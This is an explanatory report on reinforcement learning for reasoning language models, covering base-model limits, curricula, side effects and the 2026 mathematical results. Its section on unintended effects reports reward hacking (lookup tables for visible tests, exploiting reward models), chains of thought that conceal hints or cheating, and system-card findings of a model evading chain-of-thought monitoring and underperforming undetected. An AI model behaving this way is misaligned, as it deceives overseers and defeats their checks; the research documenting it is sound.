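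Longer puzzles might require only more of the same steps, so the team also tested a form of solution that the models had not practised. It removed from training every puzzle whose solution has the form $A/B+C$, along with all the four-number puzzles built on that form. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to solve them, first with three numbers and then with four. Before training, the models could write expressions of this form but very rarely did so for a puzzle that required one, even with 512 times as many samples as in training. The model therefore learned when to use an expression it could already write. The researchers deliberately take no position on whether this counts as sharpening or discovery.

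Some combinations remained difficult. To make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, a player can write

$$8/(3-8/3)$$

The model has to commit to dividing 8 by something before working out that the bracket equals one third. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model used a division like this, with the complicated part at the end, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 77% when the complicated part was at the beginning and 88% when the two halves were equal. The gap was much smaller for the 7-billion-parameter model. A system trained to write formal proofs showed a similar preference. Most of the work came in the later part in 29% of its proofs, compared with 35% of the examples it had learned from before reinforcement learning. This comparison is less reliable because Park and colleagues did not have the version of the system from just before reinforcement learning.

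### What pretraining has to supply

All these experiments start from models whose pretraining data the researchers did not control. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by pretraining their own small models (100 million parameters) on artificial word problems that each required 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses did not count.

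On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On longer problems, the result depended on which problems were used for training. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the starting model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, and the improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the starting model almost never solved. Training only on problems that were already easy, or only on the very hardest, was less effective.

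Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the pretraining data came from a given setting. The same calculation can be about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In one experiment, pretraining covered one setting thoroughly but included only two-operation problems from another. Half of the reinforcement learning problems then came from the second setting. When that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, the model failed to learn it. At 1%, still a substantial 100 million or so of 10 billion tokens, it learned to solve problems there with as many as 20 operations. The two-operation problems supplied only the basic skills, and the model learned to solve the longer problems through reinforcement learning.

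Developers can also supply missing skills through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model continues to predict text, but on a narrower selection of data. In this experiment, the data came from the range of difficulty in which the model was just beginning to succeed. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. This agrees with the earlier finding that Llama needed training on text rich in verification and backtracking before it could improve much at Countdown.

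### Curricula and longer training

If a model learns most from problems it can only just solve, the best problems for training it get harder as it improves. The model in the earlier example gets each step right half the time. It solves a two-step problem 25% of the time, so 99% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one success. For an eight-step problem, only 6% do. If practice on two-step problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will solve the eight-step problem 43% of the time, and almost every group will contain a success. A curriculum, which orders problems from easy to hard, can therefore let a model learn from problems that were almost useless for training at the start.

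Zhang's team recommends choosing problems that the model usually fails in one attempt but sometimes solves in many, and retesting the pool as the model improves. Krishnamurthy's results are consistent with this advice, since only the harder problems improved a method. Park's team suggests adding a few puzzles with the difficult shapes once training is under way. But these studies compared fixed sets of training problems and did not test a schedule that adapts to the model, so they support the reasoning behind curricula more than any particular design.

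Difficulty alone doesn't guarantee progress either. When Sun's team trained a model on greatest common divisor problems at the four lowest levels of difficulty, its accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3%.

Nvidia's ProRL is the best-known attempt to give an existing model new abilities by training it for much longer. Nvidia reported that reinforcement learning helps most on tasks where the starting model is weak and brings diminishing returns where it is strong. This fits Zhang's results, but Sun's team found no consistent relation between a model's starting accuracy and its improvement. Krishnamurthy's team cites ProRL as a case in which continued training on difficult problems seems to produce new abilities, though the team did not see this in its own experiments.

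In the comparison by Wu, Xuan and colleagues, though, ProRL made far more questions unsolvable for the model than it made solvable. Long training can therefore let a model solve new problems on some tasks while reducing the range it can solve overall. The net result depends heavily on which tasks the test includes, because a test full of problems the starting model can already solve leaves much more room for losses than for gains.

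### Predicting the outcome from the base model

These results suggest that a developer might be able to tell in advance what reinforcement learning will do. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes measuring two things in the starting model. One is how often it produces a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@k at the largest practical $k$. The other is how well it performs each component skill when told which one to use. If $q_j$ is its accuracy on skill $j$, the second measure is

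$$c=\min_j q_j$$

since a single missing skill can block the whole solution. If both measures are high, Qu expects training to make existing solutions more reliable. If the model has the skills but rarely produces a full solution, it first needs help with combining them. If it lacks a skill, it needs other training to supply that skill.

Qu tested the scheme on strings of five digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. In that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each test problem combined two to four operations. Qu fine-tuned three small models until they performed both operations almost perfectly, then gave some copies 100 or 300 examples of combinations. Every copy then received the same GRPO training.

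| Model | Examples of combinations | pass@1 before (%) | pass@64 before (%) | pass@1 after (%) | pass@64 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4 | 18.0 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1 | 89.3 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2 | 53.3 | 86.8 | 97.1 |
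| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8 | 63.3 | 97.9 | 99.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 99.8 |

Without examples of combinations, the two Qwen models, like Krishnamurthy's, learned nothing. A hundred examples were enough for occasional successes, and reinforcement learning then raised both pass@1 and pass@64 by a wide margin. Where pass@64 was already high, reinforcement learning mostly raised pass@1. The same algorithm on the same task can therefore produce results that support either side of the dispute, depending on how the developer prepared the model.

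Gemma doesn't fit the prediction. Before training, it solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, yet after training it averaged 47.6%. Qu looked for an explanation in the training problems and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. That could be as few as one success in about 21,000 attempts. Yue's team had suggested that reinforcement learning might find solutions that rare, and a test with 1,024 attempts per problem would usually have missed them.

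Measuring component skills predicted success less well. Qu also prepared models that had met the adding operation only in 300 examples of combinations. These models almost always failed when asked to perform the operation alone. By this measure, reinforcement learning should not have succeeded, but after it the models solved between 17% and 40% of the combined problems. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring component skills adds anything to measuring complete solutions.

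For now, the most useful way to forecast the result of training may be to sample the starting model on the training problems, with the same settings that training will use. A fair number of successes is a good sign, but finding none is harder to interpret, because Gemma's successes would have been easy to miss in a few thousand attempts.

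## What unintended effects did the training have?

Because RLVR rewards little besides the final answer, many other features of a response can change during training. Developers soon noticed unwanted changes, such as responses that mixed languages and long reasoning on easy questions. A less visible problem is that the chain of thought may not show how the model reached its answer.

### Mixed languages and nonsense words

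DeepSeek traces R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese to V3-Base, which was trained on text in several languages. The accuracy reward is also the same whichever language the reasoning uses, so nothing discouraged the mixing. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, so a response with 900 of 1,000 words in that language earns an extra 0.9.

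*DeepSeek-R1* tests this reward on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. The model's language became steadily less consistent during reinforcement learning unless the reward was used, in which case consistency held steady. Mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly, which DeepSeek accepted to make the output more readable. Any added reward can pull training away from accuracy, so the drop in coding scores doesn't show that mixing languages helps a model reason.

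Training can also make a model's reasoning harder to read. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes mathematics training on models distilled from R1. In several runs, especially those with a high sampling temperature, the models reached high accuracy while their chains of thought contained nonsensical tokens.

### Reward hacking

When DeepSeek trained R1 against a reward model that scored helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek had built the reward model with some care: it used 66,000 pairs of responses, had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times in random order, and kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall. DeepSeek attributes such failures to systematic errors in the reward model, which the language model learns to exploit. Using preference rewards only in R1's last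 400 training steps limited the damage but didn't fix those errors.

Verifiers are harder to exploit, but a set of code tests covers only some of a program's possible inputs. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained Google's Gemma 3 models to repair faulty programs. The prompt included the tests that determined the reward. The models learned to write lookup tables that list the expected output for each visible test. The 4-billion-parameter model soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but its accuracy on hidden ones levelled off at about 32%.

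Reward hacking also occurs in larger models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Black and colleagues (2026) found it consistently across a range of models and settings. Their study used programming problems and open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, according to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

### Too much reasoning

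R1 writes an average of 1,388 tokens to solve a school-level word problem from GSM8K. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) cut off its reasoning at various token limits and made it answer immediately. They could remove nearly half of the tokens without losing much accuracy.

Researchers sampled 50 of R1's responses to each AIME 2024 problem and sorted each problem's responses into five groups by length. Over the whole exam, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. Multiplication showed the same pattern for numbers with 7 to 11 digits. R1 always succeeded with up to 6 digits, however long it reasoned, and almost always failed with more than 12.

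Harder problems can't explain the fall in accuracy, because the comparison is between responses to the same problem. But the extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, since a response that starts badly may get longer as the model tries to recover. Marjanović and colleagues suggest this as one explanation. Another is that the model finds the right answer and then wrongly rejects it. In one seating problem with the answer 720, R1 began with a correct method but kept trying others, and arrived at 480 in its twentieth round of reasoning.

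Accuracy rewards don't penalize length, and the length bias in GRPO may have contributed to overlong responses. Asking R1 to be brief doesn't solve this, because the model has trouble keeping to a token budget given in the prompt. In a small trial, Marjanović and colleagues rewarded a model for staying within its budget and found a trade-off between keeping to the limit and accuracy.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

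A model computes its answer from both the prompt and the chain of thought, so it can reach the answer directly from the question and still write out reasoning that had little influence on it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether RLVR prevents this.

Their first measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests how far the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut a chain of $T$ tokens off after the first $k$ and find the probability $p_k$ that the model would now give its eventual answer. They compare this with $p_T$, the probability after the full chain:

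$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 throughout the chain, CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the chain and 0.9 for the rest, CIR is about 0.27 (with logarithms to base 2).

Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether a reader could reach the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once with the original question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise.

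Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train four models that could already follow instructions on 40 tasks, including geometry, ciphers and logic puzzles. Three were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the fourth was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning short made little difference to the answer. In the most extreme case, Llama's entire reasoning on one kind of number puzzle became "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the prompt.

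To check whether reasoning helped performance, the team trained the Qwen model again without letting it reason. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version did about as well as the one that reasoned, and slightly better on average. On tasks where either measure was high, reasoning gave an advantage of 18 points. Low values on both measures therefore indicate tasks that the model had learned to do without written reasoning.

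Results were better on the most difficult MATH problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. On the puzzle tasks, CIR and SR improved reliably only where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points. RLVR seems to strengthen the link between reasoning and answer when the model needs the reasoning to get the reward.

Both measures can underrate a chain of reasoning. A model that finds the answer a fifth of the way through and spends the rest of the chain checking it will get a low CIR, even if the first fifth was essential. SR can penalise a chain that makes perfect sense when read with the question but doesn't repeat the question's numbers.

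Neither measure tests whether the steps are valid. In one of the paper's examples of improved reasoning, the task is to find the area of the region where $y\geq|x|$ and $y\leq 3-|x|$. The region is a square with area 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which is the wrong shape but has the same area.

### Making the reasoning matter

A few worked examples before reinforcement learning helped a great deal. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had been close to zero and fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. They then ran RLVR as before:

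| Worked examples | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose from about 30% without examples to 50–63% with the larger sets. Like Llama in the Countdown experiments, the model apparently needed some useful reasoning to start from.

The team's other remedy, which needs no examples, adds a response's CIR or SR to its reward. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could cheat on SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so the team also scored the reasoning after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. A model might also cheat on CIR by keeping its answer uncertain until late in its reasoning.

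This approach may not carry over to other settings. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning often made vision-language models' reasoning less faithful. When the reward also required the reasoning to be consistent with the answer, the models ended up relying on shortcuts.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

Another way to test a chain of thought is to plant a hint and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges its use. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer.

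Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases. A combination of keyword matching and three other judge models gave a rate of 82.6%. Under Sonnet's classifications, the rate ranged across models from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79% of the time, but they acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 36% of the time.

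R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in an earlier study by Chen, Benton and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young suggests that the difference is due to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. The percentages therefore depend heavily on the test. Each model also answered the question without a hint only once, so some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, leaving nothing to acknowledge. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and points out that a model may also mention a hint that didn't influence its answer.

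People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, signs of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers.

### What reinforcement learning does to disclosure

Young compared finished models, so the results don't show whether reinforcement learning made them more or less open. Jia and colleagues followed models through training. In one experiment, a small Gemma model learned arithmetic with hints that were right 75% of the time. Its accuracy levelled off near 75%, the score it could get by copying the hint, and it followed wrong hints more and more often. Its chains of thought seldom mentioned the hints. The larger Gemma models that wrote lookup tables almost never revealed the tables in their reasoning.

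Those tasks rewarded a shortcut, but ordinary mathematics training had a similar effect. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO's mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints when testing it. As training went on, the model became less likely to mention a hint when it followed one.

To counter this, Jia and colleagues tried to make the model rely on what it had written. They changed the update so that only the model's processing of the chain of thought, not of the prompt or the answer, directly adjusted its parameters. The change made shortcuts easier to spot but did not remove them. In the mathematics experiment, accuracy without hints did not fall, and about 90% of the chains that followed a hint now contained its value. But the model still followed wrong hints about as often as before, and the code models still wrote lookup tables.

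A KL penalty can make cheating harder to spot. When Black's team added one, models learned to cheat on programming tasks while writing as though they were really solving them. A likely reason is that the penalty applies to every token, so it stays small if a model changes only its code and keeps its reasoning close to the original style. Openly planning to cheat would change the reasoning too, and so increase the penalty.

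### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that the model is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text.

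Reinforcement learning may not be the main cause of Astra's less legible reasoning. Forkast links it to recurrent depth, a design in which the model repeats some of its internal computation before writing a token. Forkast also reports that Astra scored 60.9% on controlling its chain of thought, up from 16.1% for Sol.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, is more cautious. It describes the model's ability to control its reasoning and complete covert side tasks as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor.

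Anthropic's card for the previous version reports how often the model showed signs during training of recognising that it was being graded, according to a summary by the company Digital Applied (2026). In coding environments where cheating the grader was a high risk, about 24% of training episodes showed these signs, and 6% showed the model trying to exploit the grading. The model almost never wrote this down, so Anthropic had to look for it in the model's internal activity. This mostly affected how the model presented its work, not the code.

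Training can also make chains of thought less informative. If the reward depends on them, a model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. DeepSeek scored only R1's final summary for helpfulness, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but scored both the reasoning and the summary for harmlessness. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, and that it affected three models before anyone noticed.

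## How far do these findings apply to the most capable models?

Most open research on reinforcement learning for reasoning studies fairly small models trained briefly on mathematics. The strongest systems of 2026 are larger, and their developers train them on a much wider range of tasks. Some of these systems have also solved open mathematical problems. A limit measured on small models is therefore not necessarily a limit on what AI can do, but these solutions don't show how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning.

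### How narrow the open evidence is

The main comparisons by Yue and colleagues used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Most experiments with invented tasks used even smaller models. The 20 models in *What Outcome RL Buys* came from only seven starting models, and all 20 were trained on competition mathematics.

Some of the findings should hold at any size, since the algorithm can reinforce only what the model samples. But how often a model finds a correct solution to a hard problem depends heavily on the model, and in the controlled experiments that frequency largely determined whether training widened coverage. A larger base model should occasionally solve many problems that a 7-billion-parameter model never does, which gives reinforcement learning more to build on. DeepSeek's own trials show that results from small models can mislead, since anyone who had tested only the two smallest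 models would have concluded that the method doesn't work.

Yue's team tested one stronger model, Magistral Medium, which the French company Mistral had trained by reinforcement learning from its general-purpose model Mistral Medium 3. As with the smaller models, Magistral solved more AIME problems than Medium 3 when each had one attempt per problem, and its lead shrank as the number of attempts grew. This is some evidence that sharpening is not limited to small models. But AIME, like other public tests, leaves little room for a new ability to show up.

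Yue and colleagues left open whether other kinds of training would do more, and suggested two: continual scaling and letting a model interact with an environment over many turns. The leading laboratories were already moving toward both.

### What developers disclose about training

When OpenAI released o3, the successor to o1, in April 2025, it said it had increased training compute by another order of magnitude and that performance was still improving. It had also used reinforcement learning to teach the model when and how to use tools, such as web search and a Python interpreter. In July 2025 xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. Neither company published how many chip-hours it used, the training problems or the algorithm.

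DeepSeek reports that training R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5.5% of the 2.66 million used to pretrain V3-Base. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the company says that all training after pretraining used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the second may include more than reinforcement learning, but they suggest that reinforcement learning accounts for a larger share of a growing total. For V3.2, DeepSeek also generated more than 1,800 artificial environments and about 85,000 prompts to train the model on search, coding and other tasks that require tools.

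The longest ScaleRL run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero, though on a far smaller model. Open research can therefore cover training runs that use about as much compute as the early ones. It can't yet show what happens when reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, or when one rollout involves hours of work with tools.

Developers have published even less about the systems behind the mathematical results of 2026. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average compute an internal model needed to produce a result, but doesn't explain how OpenAI trained the model. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* mentions that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training". That phrase doesn't specify the kind of training or what came before it.

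### Open problems solved in 2026

In mid-2025, AI's best-known achievement in mathematics was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known geometry problem, and in September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The model took 88 hours to solve Navier–Stokes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

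On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. The same internal model had tried about 4,000 open problems, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give a breakdown of the 372 on which it made progress:

| Result | Share of the 372 problems |
|---|---|
| Full solution | 63% |
| Solution of special cases | 27% |
| Complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step | 42% |
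| Counterexample to a conjecture | 21% |

The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. That is low compared with success rates on AIME, but mathematicians had failed to solve these problems. OpenAI has not said which ones the model also failed to solve, although that would have been useful evidence about its limits.

The Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. It concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed, and it had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The communities established four things:

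- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, is the right one.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem that Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted it, including two that themselves come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

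The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks and confirmed, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that the proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions, and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, so the 17 million lines are not a good measure of how much argument the theorem needs.

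These successes were part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. The previous record for a whole year was four. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade, so AI's successes were not limited to conjectures that a single example could refute.

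Open problems avoid the contamination that made some of the Qwen results hard to interpret, because a model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written. The model may still have read a lot of earlier work that helps it find a proof, just as mathematicians do.

### Which part of the system supplied the ability?

Yue's team made a claim about the difference between a trained model and the model it started from, so these proofs do not refute it. Starting from a stronger base model improves the trained model too. The result would be just as new to mathematics whether reinforcement learning taught Claude ways of working that the base model lacked or only made it reliable enough to assemble a proof whose ideas all came from pretraining.

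Telling these possibilities apart would require comparing the system with its base model, and no developer has published such a comparison. Outsiders can't run one. OpenAI had not released the model behind its October results, and Alpöge used internal versions of Claude. OpenAI also published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of its proofs.

In at least one case, part of the ability came from human guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that had worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the project to the right analogue of that setting. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says Claude left him in awe tens of times but describes only one of them, when it suggested how long to make a chain of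 constructions in the argument. His timeline starts with one of OpenAI's results from October 6, so the project also drew on what OpenAI's AI had found six weeks earlier.

The October results are harder to attribute to guidance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model mostly worked from a single prompt, which told it to resolve the problem even if the problem was open. But this claim rests on OpenAI's own account. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who would treat it as unverified until other people can use the model. Even where a computer has checked a proof, the check shows only that the proof is correct, not how OpenAI obtained it.

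Another possible explanation is the compute spent on answering. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. They point out that this rules out large teams of agents. It is still a lot of compute compared with the open experiments, and reinforcement learning may partly help by teaching models to use so many tokens well. A base model given the same budget might start repeating itself or lose track of the problem long before using it up.

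The form of the Riemann proof is a weak clue to whether pretraining or reinforcement learning was responsible for it. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge says his proof descends from an argument that Stepanov used for an analogue of the hypothesis, combined with ideas from other parts of number theory. That sounds more like a new connection, and the experiments with invented functions showed that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. However, pretraining on mathematical papers also exposes a model to many examples of people connecting distant fields.

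### Why repeated sampling stops being a usable test

Even a laboratory with access to both models would have trouble repeating Yue's experiment on tasks this long. This is an inference from the published numbers, since nobody has reported trying it.

Cost is the obvious obstacle. With at most 16,384 tokens per answer, 1,024 attempts at an AIME problem use no more than 17 million tokens. A single attempt at one of OpenAI's open problems may use as many. At $100 to $1,000 per attempt, 1,024 attempts would cost between about $100,000 and $1 million per problem, and at least $400 million for all 4,000 problems.

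More money wouldn't solve the other difficulty, which is that the result depends on the length of the task as well as on the model. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a 20-step task, that a model must get every one of $T$ steps right, with probability $q$ for each. The number of attempts it needs for an even chance of at least one success is

$$k_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-q^T)}$$

Let the base model be right 99% of the time at each step and the trained model 99.9%:

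| Steps | Base model succeeds | Attempts the base model needs for an even chance | Trained model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 1 | 98% |
| 200 | 13% | 5 | 82% |
| 2,000 | Once in 540 million attempts | 370 million | 14% |

The difference between the models is the same in every row, but a researcher who measured pass@1,024 would conclude that training had only made the base model more reliable if the tasks had 200 steps, and that it had created an ability if they had 2,000. Real models can notice and repair mistakes, so their success rates should fall more slowly than those in the table, but repairing more mistakes still helps most on long tasks.

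A base model might also fail for mundane reasons, such as not having learned how to call a tool or keep notes over millions of tokens. A developer could fine-tune it on a few examples first, but these might teach it some of the skills the experiment is meant to measure.

Testing shorter pieces of the work would be more informative. Rubinstein counts 794 modules in the shortened Riemann proof. A laboratory could take its model from before and after reinforcement learning, give each version everything up to a certain lemma, and ask it to prove that lemma, with Lean checking the proof. Both versions would have to predate the published proof. If the base model could prove nearly every lemma within a few hundred attempts, reinforcement learning would have added little to the model's ability to prove single steps. The test would reveal much less about which version could have come up with the lemmas,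 because the list of lemmas already contains much of the discovery.

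## Did progress in reasoning models outrun understanding of them?

Nearly two years after DeepSeek published its recipe, nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell how much reinforcement learning contributed to the mathematical proofs of 2026. Khatri and colleagues described a similar gap in October 2025. They wrote that developers were using far more compute for reinforcement learning, but that understanding of how to scale it had "not kept pace" and the method remained "more art than science".

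The argument that progress outran understanding runs as follows:

1. The recipe worked before anyone could explain why.
2. Researchers noticed the key behaviours in the models' output and had not specified them.
3. Basic questions about what the training does stayed open long after companies had released the models.
4. So capability can advance without understanding.

One clear case is enough to establish this conclusion. Showing that AI usually advances this way would take much more evidence, because projects that fail for lack of understanding are rarely published.

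### How well the premises hold up

Researchers knew decades before o1 why a policy gradient should raise accuracy on the training problems. But the theory doesn't predict how far accuracy will rise, whether the gain will carry over to other problems, or which base models will respond. DeepSeek had to learn by trial which base models would. *DeepSeek-R1* names hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute as the key to success, but these conditions don't explain why the training works.

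Researchers noticed models correcting themselves without having programmed them to, but this is not very surprising, because developers who use reinforcement learning set a goal and leave the method to training. OpenAI's team had also wanted its models to backtrack long before they did. The unwanted effects are better evidence that progress outran understanding, since no developer set out to make models reason in two languages or write programs that merely list the expected test outputs.

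The best evidence that progress outran understanding is the questions that remain open. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, from the University of California, Berkeley, still described the source of the gains as a matter of debate. Some practitioners were also late to measure the effect of reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* reports that when its team "finally measured this properly", reinforcement learning had raised first-attempt accuracy by about 2 points and lowered the share of problems solved in 64 attempts by about 3 points.

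| Claim or release | First serious challenge | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero developed reflection by itself (January 2025) | Its base model already reflects (March 2025) | Training made reflection more common; nobody has measured how much better it became |
| Longer responses show better reasoning (January 2025) | GRPO's length bias (March 2025) | Developers can remove the bias; its share in R1-Zero's growth is unknown |
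| Reinforcement learning adds reasoning abilities (o1, September 2024; R1, January 2025) | Base models catch up given enough attempts (April 2025) | The result depends on the base model and the problems; no public test on the strongest systems |
| Correct rewards explain the gains of Qwen models (early 2025) | Random rewards also raise scores (June 2025) | Cause still in dispute |
| Developers can monitor a model through its chain of thought (o1, September 2024) | Models often leave out hints they used (spring 2025) | OpenAI finds GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor |

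Each challenge came within about seven months, but none of the questions has a complete answer yet. Their speed depended on access to the models. Liu, Chen and colleagues could test DeepSeek's base model two months after R1 appeared because DeepSeek had released the weights. No outsider has been able to run the same test on o1. The table therefore shows only what the public knew, and OpenAI may have known more.

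The dispute has also narrowed. In early 2025 researchers asked whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or sharpens existing ones. By late 2026 they could produce either result in small models by choosing what to teach the models before reinforcement learning.

### What there was to understand

Researchers made the most progress in predicting how a score grows with compute. They had no established method for this until Khatri's team used the first half of a long run to forecast the second. The forecasts worked for recipes that train stably, on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* has since derived both the S-shaped curve and the competing straight line from one mathematical model of training. Each is an approximation that holds over part of a run.

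Researchers have patchier explanations of why changes to the algorithm help. The best one concerns the length bias, where the formula implied that wrong answers would be longer and an experiment confirmed it. But a change based on a correct analysis may still have little effect on the final score. Khatri's team compared GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation with two alternatives, including Dr. GRPO's omission of the division, and all three performed about equally well. By late 2026, practitioners were still better at diagnosing failed runs than at predicting them.

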